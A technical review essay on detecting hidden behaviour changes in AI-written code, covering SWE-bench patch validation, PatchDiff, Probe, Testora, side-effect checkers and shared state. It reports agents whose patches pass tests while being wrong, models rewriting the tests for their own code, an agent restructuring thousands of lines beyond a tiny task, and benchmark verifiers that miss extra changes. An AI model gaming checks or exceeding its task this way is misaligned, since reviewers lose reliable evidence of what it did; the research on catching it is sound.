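*AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) looks more directly at rules that nobody wrote down. It describes a translated telecom program that compiled correctly but had lost a fifteen-year-old exemption for suspended accounts. In one of the paper's test scenarios, a similar rule blocks orders from suspended accounts unless the order is to disconnect the service. The old code implies this rule through the path each kind of order takes, but never states it.

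Their system uses four model-driven agents to modernise old programs. The first lists the old program's rules, the second organises them into a specification, the third writes Python from it, and the fourth tests the result and sends failures back for correction. They tried the system on eight invented scenarios in COBOL and PL/SQL, two older languages common in business software. The scenarios contained 106 rules, 42 of them implicit.

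With GPT-4o-mini, the specification captured 92.3% of the rules on average, but the finished programs passed only 23.0% of the tests. If those figures are right, identifying the rules was much easier than producing code that followed them. Similarly, some models in *Articulate but Wrong* could state the division rule but failed to apply it.

The gap is probably less reliable than it looks. GPT-4o helped draft the reference list of rules, which may have made the list easier for a related model to match. Some programs scored zero because they didn't run, so their scores aren't evidence about any particular rule. There were also only 95 tests for the 106 rules. Most importantly for hidden behaviour, Ahmed and Galib don't report separate pass rates for explicit and implicit rules, so the results don't show that implicit rules are lost more often.

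The averages cover only eight scenarios, so a single scenario can shift them substantially. In the billing scenario, the correction step reduced the pass rate from 75.8% to 12.1%, because repairing two rules broke seven others. The four-agent system outperformed a single prompt on GPT-4o-mini but underperformed it on two stronger models. Fawcett (2026) notes in *Rebuild Dossier* that the first version of the paper reported the full system ahead on every model. The revised version tests each program using that program's own function names, which may account for much of the reversal.

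### Recording the old behaviour first

The fourth agent in that system tests new code against the extracted specification, so a rule missing from the specification may also be missing from the tests. A characterisation test instead takes its expected answer from the old program. Feathers describes the method in *Characterization Testing*. The programmer calls the old code with some input, deliberately writes a wrong expected answer such as `null`, and runs the test. The failure message shows what the code returned, and the programmer copies that value into the test.

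To test the diff method, the programmer would pass it an unsupported format and expect `null`. The test would fail and show that the method returned an error object, which the programmer would then make the expected result. If a model later changes the method to throw an exception instead, the test will fail again, and somebody will have to decide whether the change is acceptable.

*Managing the Stochastic* (2025), which builds characterisation tests into a workflow for AI-written code, warns that these tests can preserve bugs, since the behaviour they record may be wrong. Feathers accepts this, partly because he fixed a bug early on and users complained that they had relied on it. He thinks a system in production becomes, in a way, its own specification.

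The programmer also has to run the old program in its old environment when recording its behaviour. One WordPress class is supposed to split a web address into a host and a port, but under PHP 8.3 the untouched file leaves the host empty. A characterisation test recorded under PHP 8.3 would pass only if the host were empty, so Rector's repaired code would fail it. Mahmud and colleagues avoided this by basing their check on WordPress's documentation as well as the code, so the correct host is needed to pass.

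A characterisation test can also be useless without anyone noticing, for example if it compares a value with itself. The ploeh blog's *empirical characterization testing* (2025) recommends checking for this by planting a defect in the old code, confirming that the test fails, and then removing the defect.

Even a sound test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, so a test that records what the diff method does with three valid diffs would never reveal the error object.

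The tests also need to stay the same throughout the rewrite. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) examined how models regenerate a program's tests after an edit. Even when the edit left the program's behaviour unchanged, the models discarded an average of 10.9 existing tests and wrote 11.8 new ones, and the new suites covered less of the code. A model that regenerates the tests for its own rewrite could replace the test that checks for an error object with one that checks for an exception. It is safer to record the tests before the rewrite and prevent the model from editing them.

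## Patches that pass the tests but behave differently

A bug fix should change how the program behaves, at least on the inputs reported as failing, so the old program can't be used to get every expected result. The rest usually come from tests that a programmer wrote for the human fix. SWE-bench, long the most popular benchmark for AI agents that repair software, relies on such tests.

### How SWE-bench accepts a patch

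Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue, a bug report or request filed with one of 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the human fix, and returns a patch, a set of edits to that code. It doesn't see the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set pass both before and after, and are there to catch damage to unrelated functions. SWE-bench accepts a patch that passes every test in both sets.

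Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, point out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developer changed while fixing the issue. If a patch breaks something that only other test files cover, the benchmark misses it. Even running every test in the project would miss changes to behaviour that no test covers.

In early 2025, Wang and colleagues examined 877 accepted patches by three agents (CodeStory, Learn-by-Interact and OpenHands). The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that software engineers screened and OpenAI published in 2024. When they ran each project's whole test suite, 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the human fix passed. One of these patches encoded Django's session data in a form that Django's own decoder couldn't read. Removing the 68 patches lowers the agents' scores by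 4.5 percentage points on average.

### Finding an input that separates two patches

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to look for behaviour that no developer had tested. It runs differential tests on the AI patch and the human one. The hard part is finding an input that makes the two patches behave differently.

PatchDiff first skips any AI patch that matches the human patch apart from comments. For the rest, it runs the project's tests and traces function calls to find the functions through which the tests reach the edited code. It keeps at most ten, starting with those closest to the edit. For each function, it gives GPT-4o-mini both patches, the surrounding code, and an example of how an existing test reaches the edit. The model then writes ten test files meant to pass under one patch and fail under the other, and gets two rounds to repair tests that fail under both. Finally, PatchDiff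 runs each promising test 20 times under each patch and keeps those that pass all 20 times under one patch and fail at least once under the other.

That last rule is a little lax. By the binomial formula, a test that randomly fails one time in 20 on either patch would satisfy it about 46% of the time. Such tests probably account for few of the results, because they would first have to distinguish the two patches by chance.

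One example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off produced the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate is imaginary. In simplified form, the old code and the two patches are:

```python
# old code
for c in coords:
    if c.is_number and im(c):
        raise ValueError(...)

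# human patch
for c in coords:
    if c.is_number and im(c).is_zero is False:
        raise ValueError(...)

# CodeStory's patch
if evaluate:
    for c in coords:
        if c.is_number and im(c):
            raise ValueError(...)
```

`im(c)` is the imaginary part of the coordinate `c`. With evaluation off, it stays an expression instead of becoming 0, and Python treats that expression as true. The human patch checks whether the imaginary part is definitely non-zero, while CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. Both versions now create the point (1, 2), so both pass. PatchDiff's test calls `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the square root of -1. The human version raises the error, as the old code did, but CodeStory's version creates a point that SymPy is supposed to forbid.

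A reviewer could easily approve CodeStory's patch because it removes the reported error with evaluation off. Wang and colleagues could tell it was wrong only after reading the definitions of `im` and `is_zero`, which are not part of the change.

PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 accepted patches (29.6%). Wang and colleagues call these patches suspicious. On average, running all the developers' tests missed 82.7% of them.

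### What the differences amounted to

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 suspicious patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

The 82.7% figure is therefore easy to read too much into. Of the 77 patches, 11 had also failed the wider developer tests, and all 11 were wrong. Only PatchDiff flagged the other 66, and the researchers confirmed another 11 of those (one in six) as wrong.

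From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). The estimate effectively counts every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would put the share of accepted patches that are wrong at about 31% and the inflation at about 18 points. Most of this range comes from disagreement about what the code was supposed to do, so more testing wouldn't narrow it much.

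One undecided case concerns Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Saving a figure to a file crashed because the figure contained a canvas, an object that Python couldn't save. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out, so a reloaded figure has none. The human patch looks the canvas up when a program accesses it, so the canvas is still available after reloading. The only request in the issue was for saving to work. Probably only Matplotlib's maintainers could say whether the contract requires a reloaded figure to have a canvas.

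The objection that a difference is not an error is therefore correct, and researchers do sometimes confuse the two. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite the 29.6% as the share of patches that are "behaviorally incorrect", a stronger claim than Wang and colleagues made. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (November 2026) audited 33 studies and benchmarks and asked researchers to report separately the differences a tool finds, the faults people confirm, and the cases they can't settle.

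A difference in behaviour is still a good reason to inspect a patch. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues recount, generated tests flagged 16 of 257 Java patches that other researchers had labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten were mislabelled and six were false alarms. Finding no difference is only weak evidence that a patch is correct. Neither the wider tests nor PatchDiff flagged 594 of the 877 patches, and nobody inspected those, so some may be wrong.

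In 21 of the 77 inspected patches, behaviour differed because the AI patch changed something that the human patch left alone. Only 4 differed because the AI patch omitted a change. One patch for Django fixed the reported bug but also repeated a line that adds an entry to a list, so entries appeared twice. Wang and colleagues suggest treating extra changes as a warning sign. They attribute 8 of the 22 wrong patches to such changes, so about 38% of the patches with extra changes were wrong, against 25% of the others, though a gap that size could easily be chance in 77 patches.

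### New tests from altered human patches

PatchDiff writes tests for one AI patch at a time. Probe, a method Li and colleagues released in April 2026, looks for gaps in the tests before any agent has submitted a patch.

Probe makes altered copies of the human patch and runs the existing tests on them. It makes some copies with 32 kinds of mechanical edit, such as changing `==` to `!=`. GPT-5-mini writes the others, which are meant to be plausible but slightly wrong. If a copy passes every test, the tests leave some behaviour unchecked. Probe then gives GPT-5-mini the human patch and the surviving copy, and prompts it to write tests that the human patch passes and the copy fails. Probe discards any test that fails on a harmless rewrite of the human patch, such as one with renamed variables, because that test depends on how the code is written. A model also screens out tests that look too closely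 tied to the human patch.

A Django issue shows why this can work. The function `escape()` replaces special characters in web text with codes, and the human patch changed the format of those codes. It also changed `urlize()`, which has to turn the codes back into characters when it processes web addresses. The developers' test checks only the output of `escape()`. When Probe altered the `urlize()` half of the human patch, the tests still passed, so it wrote a test that runs text through both functions. A patch by an agent called Trae failed that test because it had changed `escape()` but left `urlize()` written for the old format.

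At least one altered copy survived the tests in 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (77%). That figure may overstate the gaps in the tests, since some survivors could behave exactly like the human patch. Probe ended up with usable tests that each separate a survivor from the human patch for 211 tasks (42%). Mechanical edits survived in only 50 tasks, while the model's versions survived in 380. The model had an advantage because it was given the tests and asked for changes likely to pass them. Still, a test suite that catches crude planted defects may miss subtler ones.

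Li and colleagues ran the new tests on accepted patches from ten leading agents. The tests rejected 329 of roughly 3,850, and the agents' scores fell by between 4.2 and 9.0 percentage points. The researchers then examined 66 of the rejected patches to see what the new tests checked that the old ones didn't.

| What the new test does | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses inputs on which right and nearly right code differ | 36 | Numbers for which rounding and cutting off the fraction give different results |
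| Follows a result through later functions | 27 | Text that passes through `escape()` and then `urlize()` |
| Changes an object's state before testing it | 3 | A database query that has already run |

In the third example, a Django patch was supposed to make deleting records more efficient. The old tests deleted records through a new query object. The new tests ran the query before deleting the records, and some patches that had worked on a new object failed. The stored rate in the shop's `quote` function is hard to test for the same reason, except that the module holds the state instead of the query object. Three in 66 is a poor guide to how common such faults are, because the figure also depends on how often GPT-5-mini tested for them.

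The judgements in this study are surprisingly clear-cut compared with those in the PatchDiff sample, which left 51 patches undecided. Li and colleagues state in one place that every rejected patch they inspected was invalid, but in another that one rejection was ambiguous. Discarding 302 of 1,316 candidate tests because they depended on implementation details must have helped. But the researchers were judging their own tool, and they sorted rejections into genuine faults and overfitting to the human patch, which left less room for undecided cases.

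Even the strengthened tests are far from complete. Probe rejected 329 patches, and an earlier tool, UTBoost, rejected 129 patches from the same agents, but only 14 patches were rejected by both.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Adding tests can also make a benchmark worse if the tests require details specific to the human patch. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, another project that strengthened SWE-bench Verified. Its researchers checked their new tests for all 500 tasks, found this problem in 53 of them, and had to revise or remove the faulty tests before using the rest.

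The original tests have this fault as well. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found that 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the task description. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that requires a particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that calls the function something else fails. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for functionality that wasn't in the description.

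The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce human patches or task descriptions from memory. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed".

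Tests that accept wrong patches can therefore raise an agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, and tests that reject correct patches can lower it. The PatchDiff and Probe results measure only the first error, so subtracting 6 or 7 points from the score would not give the agent's true ability.

### Checking a patch when no human patch exists

PatchDiff and Probe both need a human patch, and a reviewer looking at a fix for an open issue doesn't have one. Agents often write their own tests to check a patch. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed model-written tests, but 50 of them (22%) failed the benchmark's own tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33%) failed. A model that misreads an issue may put the same misreading into both the patch and the test.

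*SWEPatchTest* (2026) benchmarks generated tests by running them on many correct and incorrect patches for the same issue. Wu and colleagues report that with the strongest set-up, the tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the human patch in 59.3% of tasks. They also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one in only 9.2%. This standard is strict, since one wrong verdict fails the whole task, and the labels come from official tests that have their own weaknesses. Still, tests that reproduce a bug are clearly much easier to write than tests that distinguish correct fixes from incorrect ones.

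*DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses the unpatched program as the reference for checking security patches that fix crashes. A good patch should stop the crash without changing what the program does on inputs that never crashed it. In one example, from the smart-card software OpenSC, a number in a file name could point outside a list and crash the program. A wrong patch prevents the crash by rejecting every name that the program can read, valid or not. This patch builds and passes the project's tests, but running both versions on a single valid name reveals the error, because only the unpatched program creates the file.

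Sarker and Lahiri tested ways to detect incorrect patches for 118 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. They used 134 good patches, which were the developers' own or equivalent to them, and created 251 incorrect ones by planting defects in the developers' patches. Every patch stopped the original crash. Running the patched programs on benign inputs and watching for new crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the incorrect patches. Comparing the patched and unpatched programs on the same inputs caught 64%, with a false alarm rate of 18%.

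The choice of inputs mattered about as much as the comparison:

| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compare runs on altered copies of the crashing input | 10% | 6% |
| Compare runs on inputs that a model wrote from the code and crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Compare runs on inputs that a model designed to expose a suspected difference | 64% | 18% |
| Have the model read both versions, without running them | 79% | 19% |

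The last row is good news for model reviewers, with caveats. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, had to name an input and trace its path through both versions, which is more than most reviewers do. When the researchers turned its claims into runnable inputs, only 65% of the benign ones produced a difference, so many of its specific claims failed even where its verdict on the patch was right. The planted defects were also mechanical edits, such as reversed conditions and off-by-one errors, which may be easier to spot by reading than the mistakes agents make on their own.

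Some of the false alarms come from how DeepDiff compares programs. It records the values that the patched function writes to its variables, so it can flag a renamed variable that no caller would notice. Sarker and Lahiri attribute 29% of the false alarms to limitations like this. Other false alarms are real changes that the developer intended. For example, another OpenSC function crashed because it released memory when an operation returned 0 and then used that memory. The developer's patch instead releases the memory and reports an error when the result is negative. The old program ignored negative results and carried on without crashing, so DeepDiff flags the correct patch. Ignoring those results was itself a fault, which makes the unpatched program a bad reference for this behaviour.

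False alarms would make up a larger share of warnings in ordinary use, where fewer patches would be wrong than the 65% in this experiment. If 11% were wrong, as Wang and colleagues estimate for accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 1,000 patches would produce about 70 correct warnings and 160 false ones. Each warning includes an input on which the two programs behave differently, so a developer can run it and decide whether the change was intended.

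## Side effects that the description leaves out

When a test shows that a patch has changed a program's behaviour, someone still has to decide whether the author intended the change. The pull request's title and description can help, because they usually give the purpose of the patch. For example, a difference in rounding is expected if the description mentions a new rounding rule, but it is probably a mistake if the description mentions only a faster function. Without relying on the description, a tester can also compare the program's state before and after a call to find changes that don't appear in the result.

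### Using the pull request as an oracle

*Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, a tool that compares a pull request's text with what the code does. Testora gives GPT-4o-mini the changed code and asks for up to 40 short example programs, half ordinary uses and half corner cases. Testora then runs each example on the code from before and after the pull request and compares the printed output, including any error messages. It discards examples that crash both versions and differences that disappear on a second run.

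For each remaining difference, the model receives the pull request's title, description, commit messages and discussion, along with the example and both outputs. It then answers five questions: whether the difference is noteworthy, whether randomness could explain it, whether the example uses only public functions, whether the inputs are legal, and whether the difference matches the developer's intent. Testora reports the difference only if all five answers indicate an unintended change.

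One pull request to SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, was meant to make the function `differential_entropy` work with more kinds of array. On a list of 14 whole numbers, the function's result changed from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The pull request contained no mention of a new calculation, so Testora reported the difference. SciPy's developers had already merged the change without noticing the problem, and they fixed it after Pradel told them. In another SciPy pull request, the last few digits of a result changed, but better precision was part of the description, so Testora didn't report it.

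Testora found 30 unintended changes in four Python projects. Nineteen were regressions, and the developers confirmed 10 of the 13 that Pradel reported to them. The other 11 changes were accidental repairs, which are also hidden behaviours but unlikely to draw complaints. For example, a pull request meant to speed up grouping in pandas, a data analysis library, also stopped the function from crashing on missing values.

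To measure how well the model distinguished unintended differences from intended ones, Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand, 25 as unintended and 139 as intended. The model detected 60% of the unintended differences, and 58% of its warnings were correct, which works out to about 15 hits and 11 false alarms. It wrongly flagged only about 8% of the intended differences, but these were so much more common that false alarms made up about four in ten warnings. Each pull request took 12.3 minutes to check and cost $0.003 in model fees, so the developer time spent on false alarms probably costs more.

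The 60% also covers only differences that Testora's examples had already exposed, so Testora must detect a smaller share of all unintended changes. Side effects are especially easy for it to miss. A typical example for the shop's `quote` function would print the total, and Testora would notice the reordered basket only if the example also printed the basket after the call. The first of the five questions could also cause misses, since a model might dismiss a change from 2 to 2.0 as formatting.

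### Reaching the changed code

Many generated tests never run the changed lines. The change may be in a private function, which outside code isn't supposed to call, and the model may not know which public function leads to it. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) traces calls backwards from the changed function to a public one and tells the model in the prompt how to call it. After a round of tests, it marks the changed lines that the closest test didn't reach and prompts the model to try again.

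The researchers compared DiffTestGen with Testora on 439 pull requests, using GPT-5-mini for both. They also tried a version of Testora that requests five times as many tests.

| Method | Pull requests with a difference | Changed lines run | Model fees per pull request | Minutes per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testora | 251 | 77.1% | $0.018 | 8.9 |
| Testora with more tests | 277 | 80.7% | $0.045 | 25.4 |
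| DiffTestGen | 350 | 92.7% | $0.041 | 15.9 |

Requesting more tests added 26 pull requests, while giving Testora only the calling instructions added 79. One pull request to Keras, a machine-learning library, added a single line, but every test from both versions of Testora crashed before reaching it because the model had guessed the wrong place to import the function from.

Finding more differences is only useful if some of them are unintended. In 70 pull requests, only DiffTestGen found a difference. Hu and colleagues ran Testora's intent check on up to five tests from each, and the check flagged seven pull requests. On inspection, five contained real regressions and two were false alarms. The project's developers had already found and fixed two of the five regressions.

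Nobody inspected the 63 pull requests that the intent check passed. If the check detected 60% of regressions here, as it did in Pradel's sample, those 63 would contain about three more regressions. Even so, the great majority of the new differences were probably intended, as one would expect of pull requests, which are meant to change something.

Both studies used pull requests to established open-source projects, not a sample of AI-written code. A coding agent often writes the description as well as the code, which could weaken the method. If the agent that rewrote `quote` noted that halves now round to the nearest even number, Testora could reasonably classify the rounding change as intended, but the accounts department's script would still break. If the agent wrote only "modernise `quote`", the description would not make clear whether the rounding change was intended, and the model's classification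 would be a guess.

*ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) describes an agent that writes tests without considering intent. The tests fail on the old code and pass on the new, so that later edits can't undo the change unnoticed. The agent produced at least one such test for 383 of 426 pull requests (89.9%) with GPT-5-mini and for 264 (62.0%) with GPT-4o. These tests are good evidence that behaviour changed. But their expected results come from the new code, so if a rewrite has dropped a quirk of the old code by mistake, the tests may pass only if the mistake stays.

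### Restructuring that nobody requested

Some agents change far more than the task needs. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to delete three lines of unused code and changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. In another project, an agent that only had to lengthen a timeout in an unreliable test added so much defensive code that the developers told it to keep its changes to a minimum.

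Most of this is refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. Any change in behaviour that a test traces to a refactoring is therefore unintended. The extra lines also give the reviewer more code in which to miss such a change.

The two anecdotes are atypical. Tian and colleagues examined 3,691 patches that agents wrote for 128 issues in Java projects, none of which included a request for refactoring. About 21% of the agents' patches contained refactoring, compared with 37% of the human patches for the same issues. The agents also averaged fewer refactorings per patch, 0.66 against 1.75. The twelve models were from 2024 and 2025, so current agents may behave differently, but the study provides no evidence that agents refactor more than people do.

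The paper also reports that 50% to 71% of agent patches contain an unnecessary or unsafe refactoring, as judged by a language model. This is presumably a share of the patches that contain refactoring, since only 21% of all patches do. Patches with refactoring were less likely to compile, but Tian and colleagues found no significant link with whether they resolved the issue. None of these figures measures side effects. Renaming a variable is a refactoring and usually harmless, while replacing `sorted(items)` with `items.sort()` is a tiny edit that reorders the caller's list.

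### Comparing state before and after a call

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, ran 128 functions to determine their effects. The functions operate simulated services such as a file system, a messaging app and a stock-trading account. They come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which ranks models by how well they use software tools. The functions' descriptions cover arguments and results but not effects, so a model can't learn from them that a call deletes a file or spends money.

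The researchers recorded a service's state before and after calling a function. They classed the function as a write if any successful call changed the state, and as a read otherwise. They made about 2,000 successful test calls from many starting states and added logged calls from earlier experiments. This gave 79 reads and 49 writes.

The `cd` function changes the current folder, which the simulator stores in a private variable. The leaderboard's checker compares only public variables, so a model can move to the wrong folder and still pass, unless a later call depends on the current folder. By the paper's definition `cd` is a write, but the breakdown by service doesn't include it among the 49 writes, so the 79 reads seem to include a function that changes state.

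This study didn't measure how often people and models can tell reads from writes without running the code. Its four annotators (the two researchers, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1) labelled only which functions were destructive, meaning that the effect reaches someone else or can't be undone. All four agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. Their overall agreement on the writes, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On three functions, the two humans disagreed with the two models. For example, only the models counted overwriting a file as deleting data.

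Kovalenko and Redchych call hand labelling error-prone because they had earlier labelled `cd` as a write and `mv`, which moves a file, as destructive. But `cd` does change state, and `mv` is still destructive in the new study's final labels. These look more like disagreements about definitions than failures to notice what the code does.

They then added the labels to the functions' descriptions and ran eight models again. Accuracy did not change significantly for any model. Destructive calls that the task didn't require fell slightly for three models and rose for the other five. The prompt didn't tell the models to use the labels, so an explicit instruction might help, but describing an effect doesn't guarantee that a model will take it into account.

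### Checkers that overlook extra changes

A correct run makes the requested change (the postcondition) and leaves everything else alone (the frame condition). Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether the automatic checkers of two benchmarks for AI agents enforce the frame condition. He took correct solutions, edited them by hand to make an extra change, and confirmed that change separately before looking at the checker's result.

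In one AppWorld task, an agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The correct solution sends three. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker received two requests, and the checker passed the run because it matched requests to coworkers by name but never counted them. Repeating the last write added records in five of the 16 task types he examined, and the checkers missed the extra records in two of those. With a count added, those two checkers rejected all six duplicates and still accepted all six correct runs.

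WorkArena, which tests agents on business software in a web browser, has a script meant to detect when an agent fills in a field outside the task. The script stores its warning in the web page, so the warning is lost when the form is submitted and a new page loads. When the checker ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs with an extra field. Checking after every entry caught most extra fields, but missed text fields and links to other records if they were filled in last.

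By contrast, neither checker passed any run in which Abrich's edits had left the requested work undone or wrong. Abrich read the checkers before designing the edits, which partly explains the contrast and means the results can't show how common such gaps are.

Both this study and CAREFUL-Bench concern agents using test versions of software tools, not reviewers reading AI-written code. But ordinary code tests can have the same gap. For example, a test that checks only the total from `quote` covers the postcondition but not the frame condition.

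### A snapshot test for `quote`

Adding the list-copy check to an ordinary test of the total covers both conditions:

```python
import copy

basket = [30, 10, 20]
before = copy.deepcopy(basket)
total = quote(basket, "USD")

assert total == 60         # postcondition
assert basket == before    # frame condition
```

The old function passes. The rewrite returns the right total but leaves the basket as `[10, 20, 30]`, so it fails the last line. The copy is essential because if the third line were `before = basket`, both names would refer to the same list, and the comparison would succeed whatever `quote` did to it. An ordinary copy would be enough for a list of numbers, but `deepcopy` also works if each item is an object with its own contents.

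This snapshot contains only the basket, so it misses the stored exchange rate, which persists between calls. The tester could add the module's variables and would then see `_rate` change from `None` to 1. But no snapshot can include everything, because a function may write to a file, send an email or update a database on another computer. In the simulator that Kovalenko and Redchych used, the function for contacting customer support changes nothing, because the simulator doesn't model a support desk. They also left some state out on purpose, including a stored price that `get_flight_cost` saves and `book_flight` later uses. A snapshot can also miss a change that a function undoes before it returns.

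Rewrites can lose side effects as well as add them. The old `quote` calls `load_rate` every time, and the rewrite calls it only once. If `load_rate` records each lookup in a log, most of the entries will be missing after the rewrite. A differential test can catch this if it compares the changes each version makes from the same starting state. This comparison also avoids a false alarm when both versions make the same change, which callers may expect.

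Like a characterisation test, a snapshot test misses effects on paths that its inputs never reach. For example, one function in CAREFUL-Bench is supposed to fetch the outside temperature but always returns an error, and the researchers classed it as a read after 82 failed calls. That is reasonable for the simulator, but the failed calls can't show whether a working version would also save the temperature somewhere.

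### How well models read side effects

A reviewer who reads the code can consider paths that no test runs, if they understand what each line changes. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on whether models understand this. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small edit, and it is equivalent if it behaves like the original on every input. The researchers tested whether models given pairs of Java or C functions could tell which mutants were equivalent.

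They then sorted 129 wrong answers by cause. The largest group, with 37, mainly involved `++` and `--`, which add 1 to a variable or subtract 1 from it in the middle of a larger expression. In the paper's example, the edit is one symbol:

```c
distance = (int) fdist;      // original
distance = (int) --fdist;    // mutant
```

The model judged the two versions equivalent, which the researchers attribute to its failure to notice that `--` permanently changes `fdist`. But the function never uses `fdist` again, so this example shows a model misjudging a value rather than a side effect. The mutant behaves differently because `distance` receives -1 instead of 0, which would also happen if the line subtracted 1 without changing `fdist`.

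The 37 errors, 29% of the total, are also less striking given that edits inserting `++` or `--` made up about 27% of the test pairs. By the paper's accuracy figures, the best models got about 94% of these edits right, the same as their overall rate. They did worse on edits to comparisons such as `>=`, getting about 89% right.

The 129 errors appear to come from those best models, which are small models the researchers trained specifically for this task. General chat models did much worse without such training. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on only 30% of the C edits with `++` or `--`, probably because it reported differences in most of the pairs that behaved identically. GPT-3.5 Turbo is far behind current models, and no pair resembled a function that reorders its caller's list. The study is therefore weak evidence that side effects are unusually hard for models to read.

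### Effects that a compiler can check

Programmers call a function pure if its result depends only on its arguments and it changes nothing else. A purity analysis checks code, without running it, for functions that break this rule. It starts from operations known to change something, such as assigning to a global variable or writing to a file, and marks the functions that contain them. Then it marks every function that calls a marked one, and repeats this until none are left to mark. Unlike a snapshot test, it examines every path in the code.

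Some languages build similar information into a function's type, so that the compiler rejects code with an undeclared effect. In Haskell, a function that prints or reads a file has `IO` in its result type, and so does any function that uses it in the normal way. Rust applies a related rule to arguments. A function that takes `&[i64]` can read a list of whole numbers but can't reorder it. To sort the list in place, it has to take `&mut [i64]`, and every caller has to write `&mut` too. If the shop's program were in Rust, the rewritten `quote` would either fail to compile or have a visibly different signature. Kovalenko and Redchych mention a 2026 project by Odersky and colleagues that applies this idea to AI agents by having them write code in which a type system tracks what the code is allowed to do.

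Python makes such analysis much harder because so much is determined only when the program runs. The assignment to `_rate` is easy to find because the keyword `global` marks it. But whether `items.sort()` changes the caller's data depends on what `items` is, since another class could define a `sort` method that returns a new list. The program could also replace `load_rate` with a different function while running. Even `price * rate` can have side effects, because a class can define its own multiplication. A cautious analysis has to flag nearly every function and so raises too many false alarms to be useful, while a lenient one misses real effects.

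Optional type hints recover some of the protection. If the shop declares `items` as a `Sequence[float]`, a type checker such as mypy will reject `items.sort()`, because `Sequence` has no `sort` method. Python does not enforce the hint, so somebody has to run the checker. A model could change the hint to `list[float]` in the same rewrite, but the reviewer would then at least see a change in the function's signature.

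## State kept in a module: results that depend on what ran before

A snapshot around one call to the rewritten `quote` shows that `_rate` has changed, but the wrong price appears only in a later call. Suppose the shop has these two tests, with a dollar again worth 150 yen:

```python
def test_dollars():
    assert quote([10], "USD") == 10

def test_yen():
    assert quote([10], "JPY") == 1500
```

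The rewrite passes either test in a freshly started program, but it can't pass both in the same one:

| Run | `test_dollars` | `test_yen` |
|---|---|---|
| Each test alone | passes | passes |
| Dollars, then yen | passes | fails (10 instead of 1500) |
| Yen, then dollars | fails (1500 instead of 10) | passes |

The old `quote` passes both tests in either order. The bug is in the new version, but a developer investigating the failure will probably rerun the failing test by itself, see it pass, and conclude that the test is unreliable.

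### Other places where state persists

The obvious repair is to store one rate per currency:

```python
_rates = {}

def rate_for(currency):
    if currency not in _rates:
        _rates[currency] = load_rate(currency)
    return _rates[currency]
```

Both tests now pass in any order. But the function stores each exchange rate under a key that contains the currency and not the date, so a web server that starts on Monday and runs all week will still use Monday's rate on Friday. A cache key is incomplete if it leaves out anything the result depends on, and tests that finish in a second are unlikely to reveal a missing date.

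In Python, a default argument can also hold state:

```python
def add_item(price, basket=[]):
    basket.append(price)
    return basket
```

Python creates the default list once, when it defines the function, and reuses it in every call that doesn't supply a basket. If one customer's call is `add_item(10)` and the next customer's is `add_item(20)`, the second call returns `[10, 20]`. A reader sees no variable for the shared list at the top of the file, and could take the signature to mean that each call starts with an empty basket.

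Objects that several calls share can cause the same problem. A database connection may carry an unfinished transaction or a changed setting from one call to the next, and the database query in Probe's tests behaved differently once it had already run. Mocks, which stand in for real functions in tests, can also carry state, because a mock usually counts how often the program calls it and keeps that count until somebody clears it.

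### Victims, polluters and brittle tests

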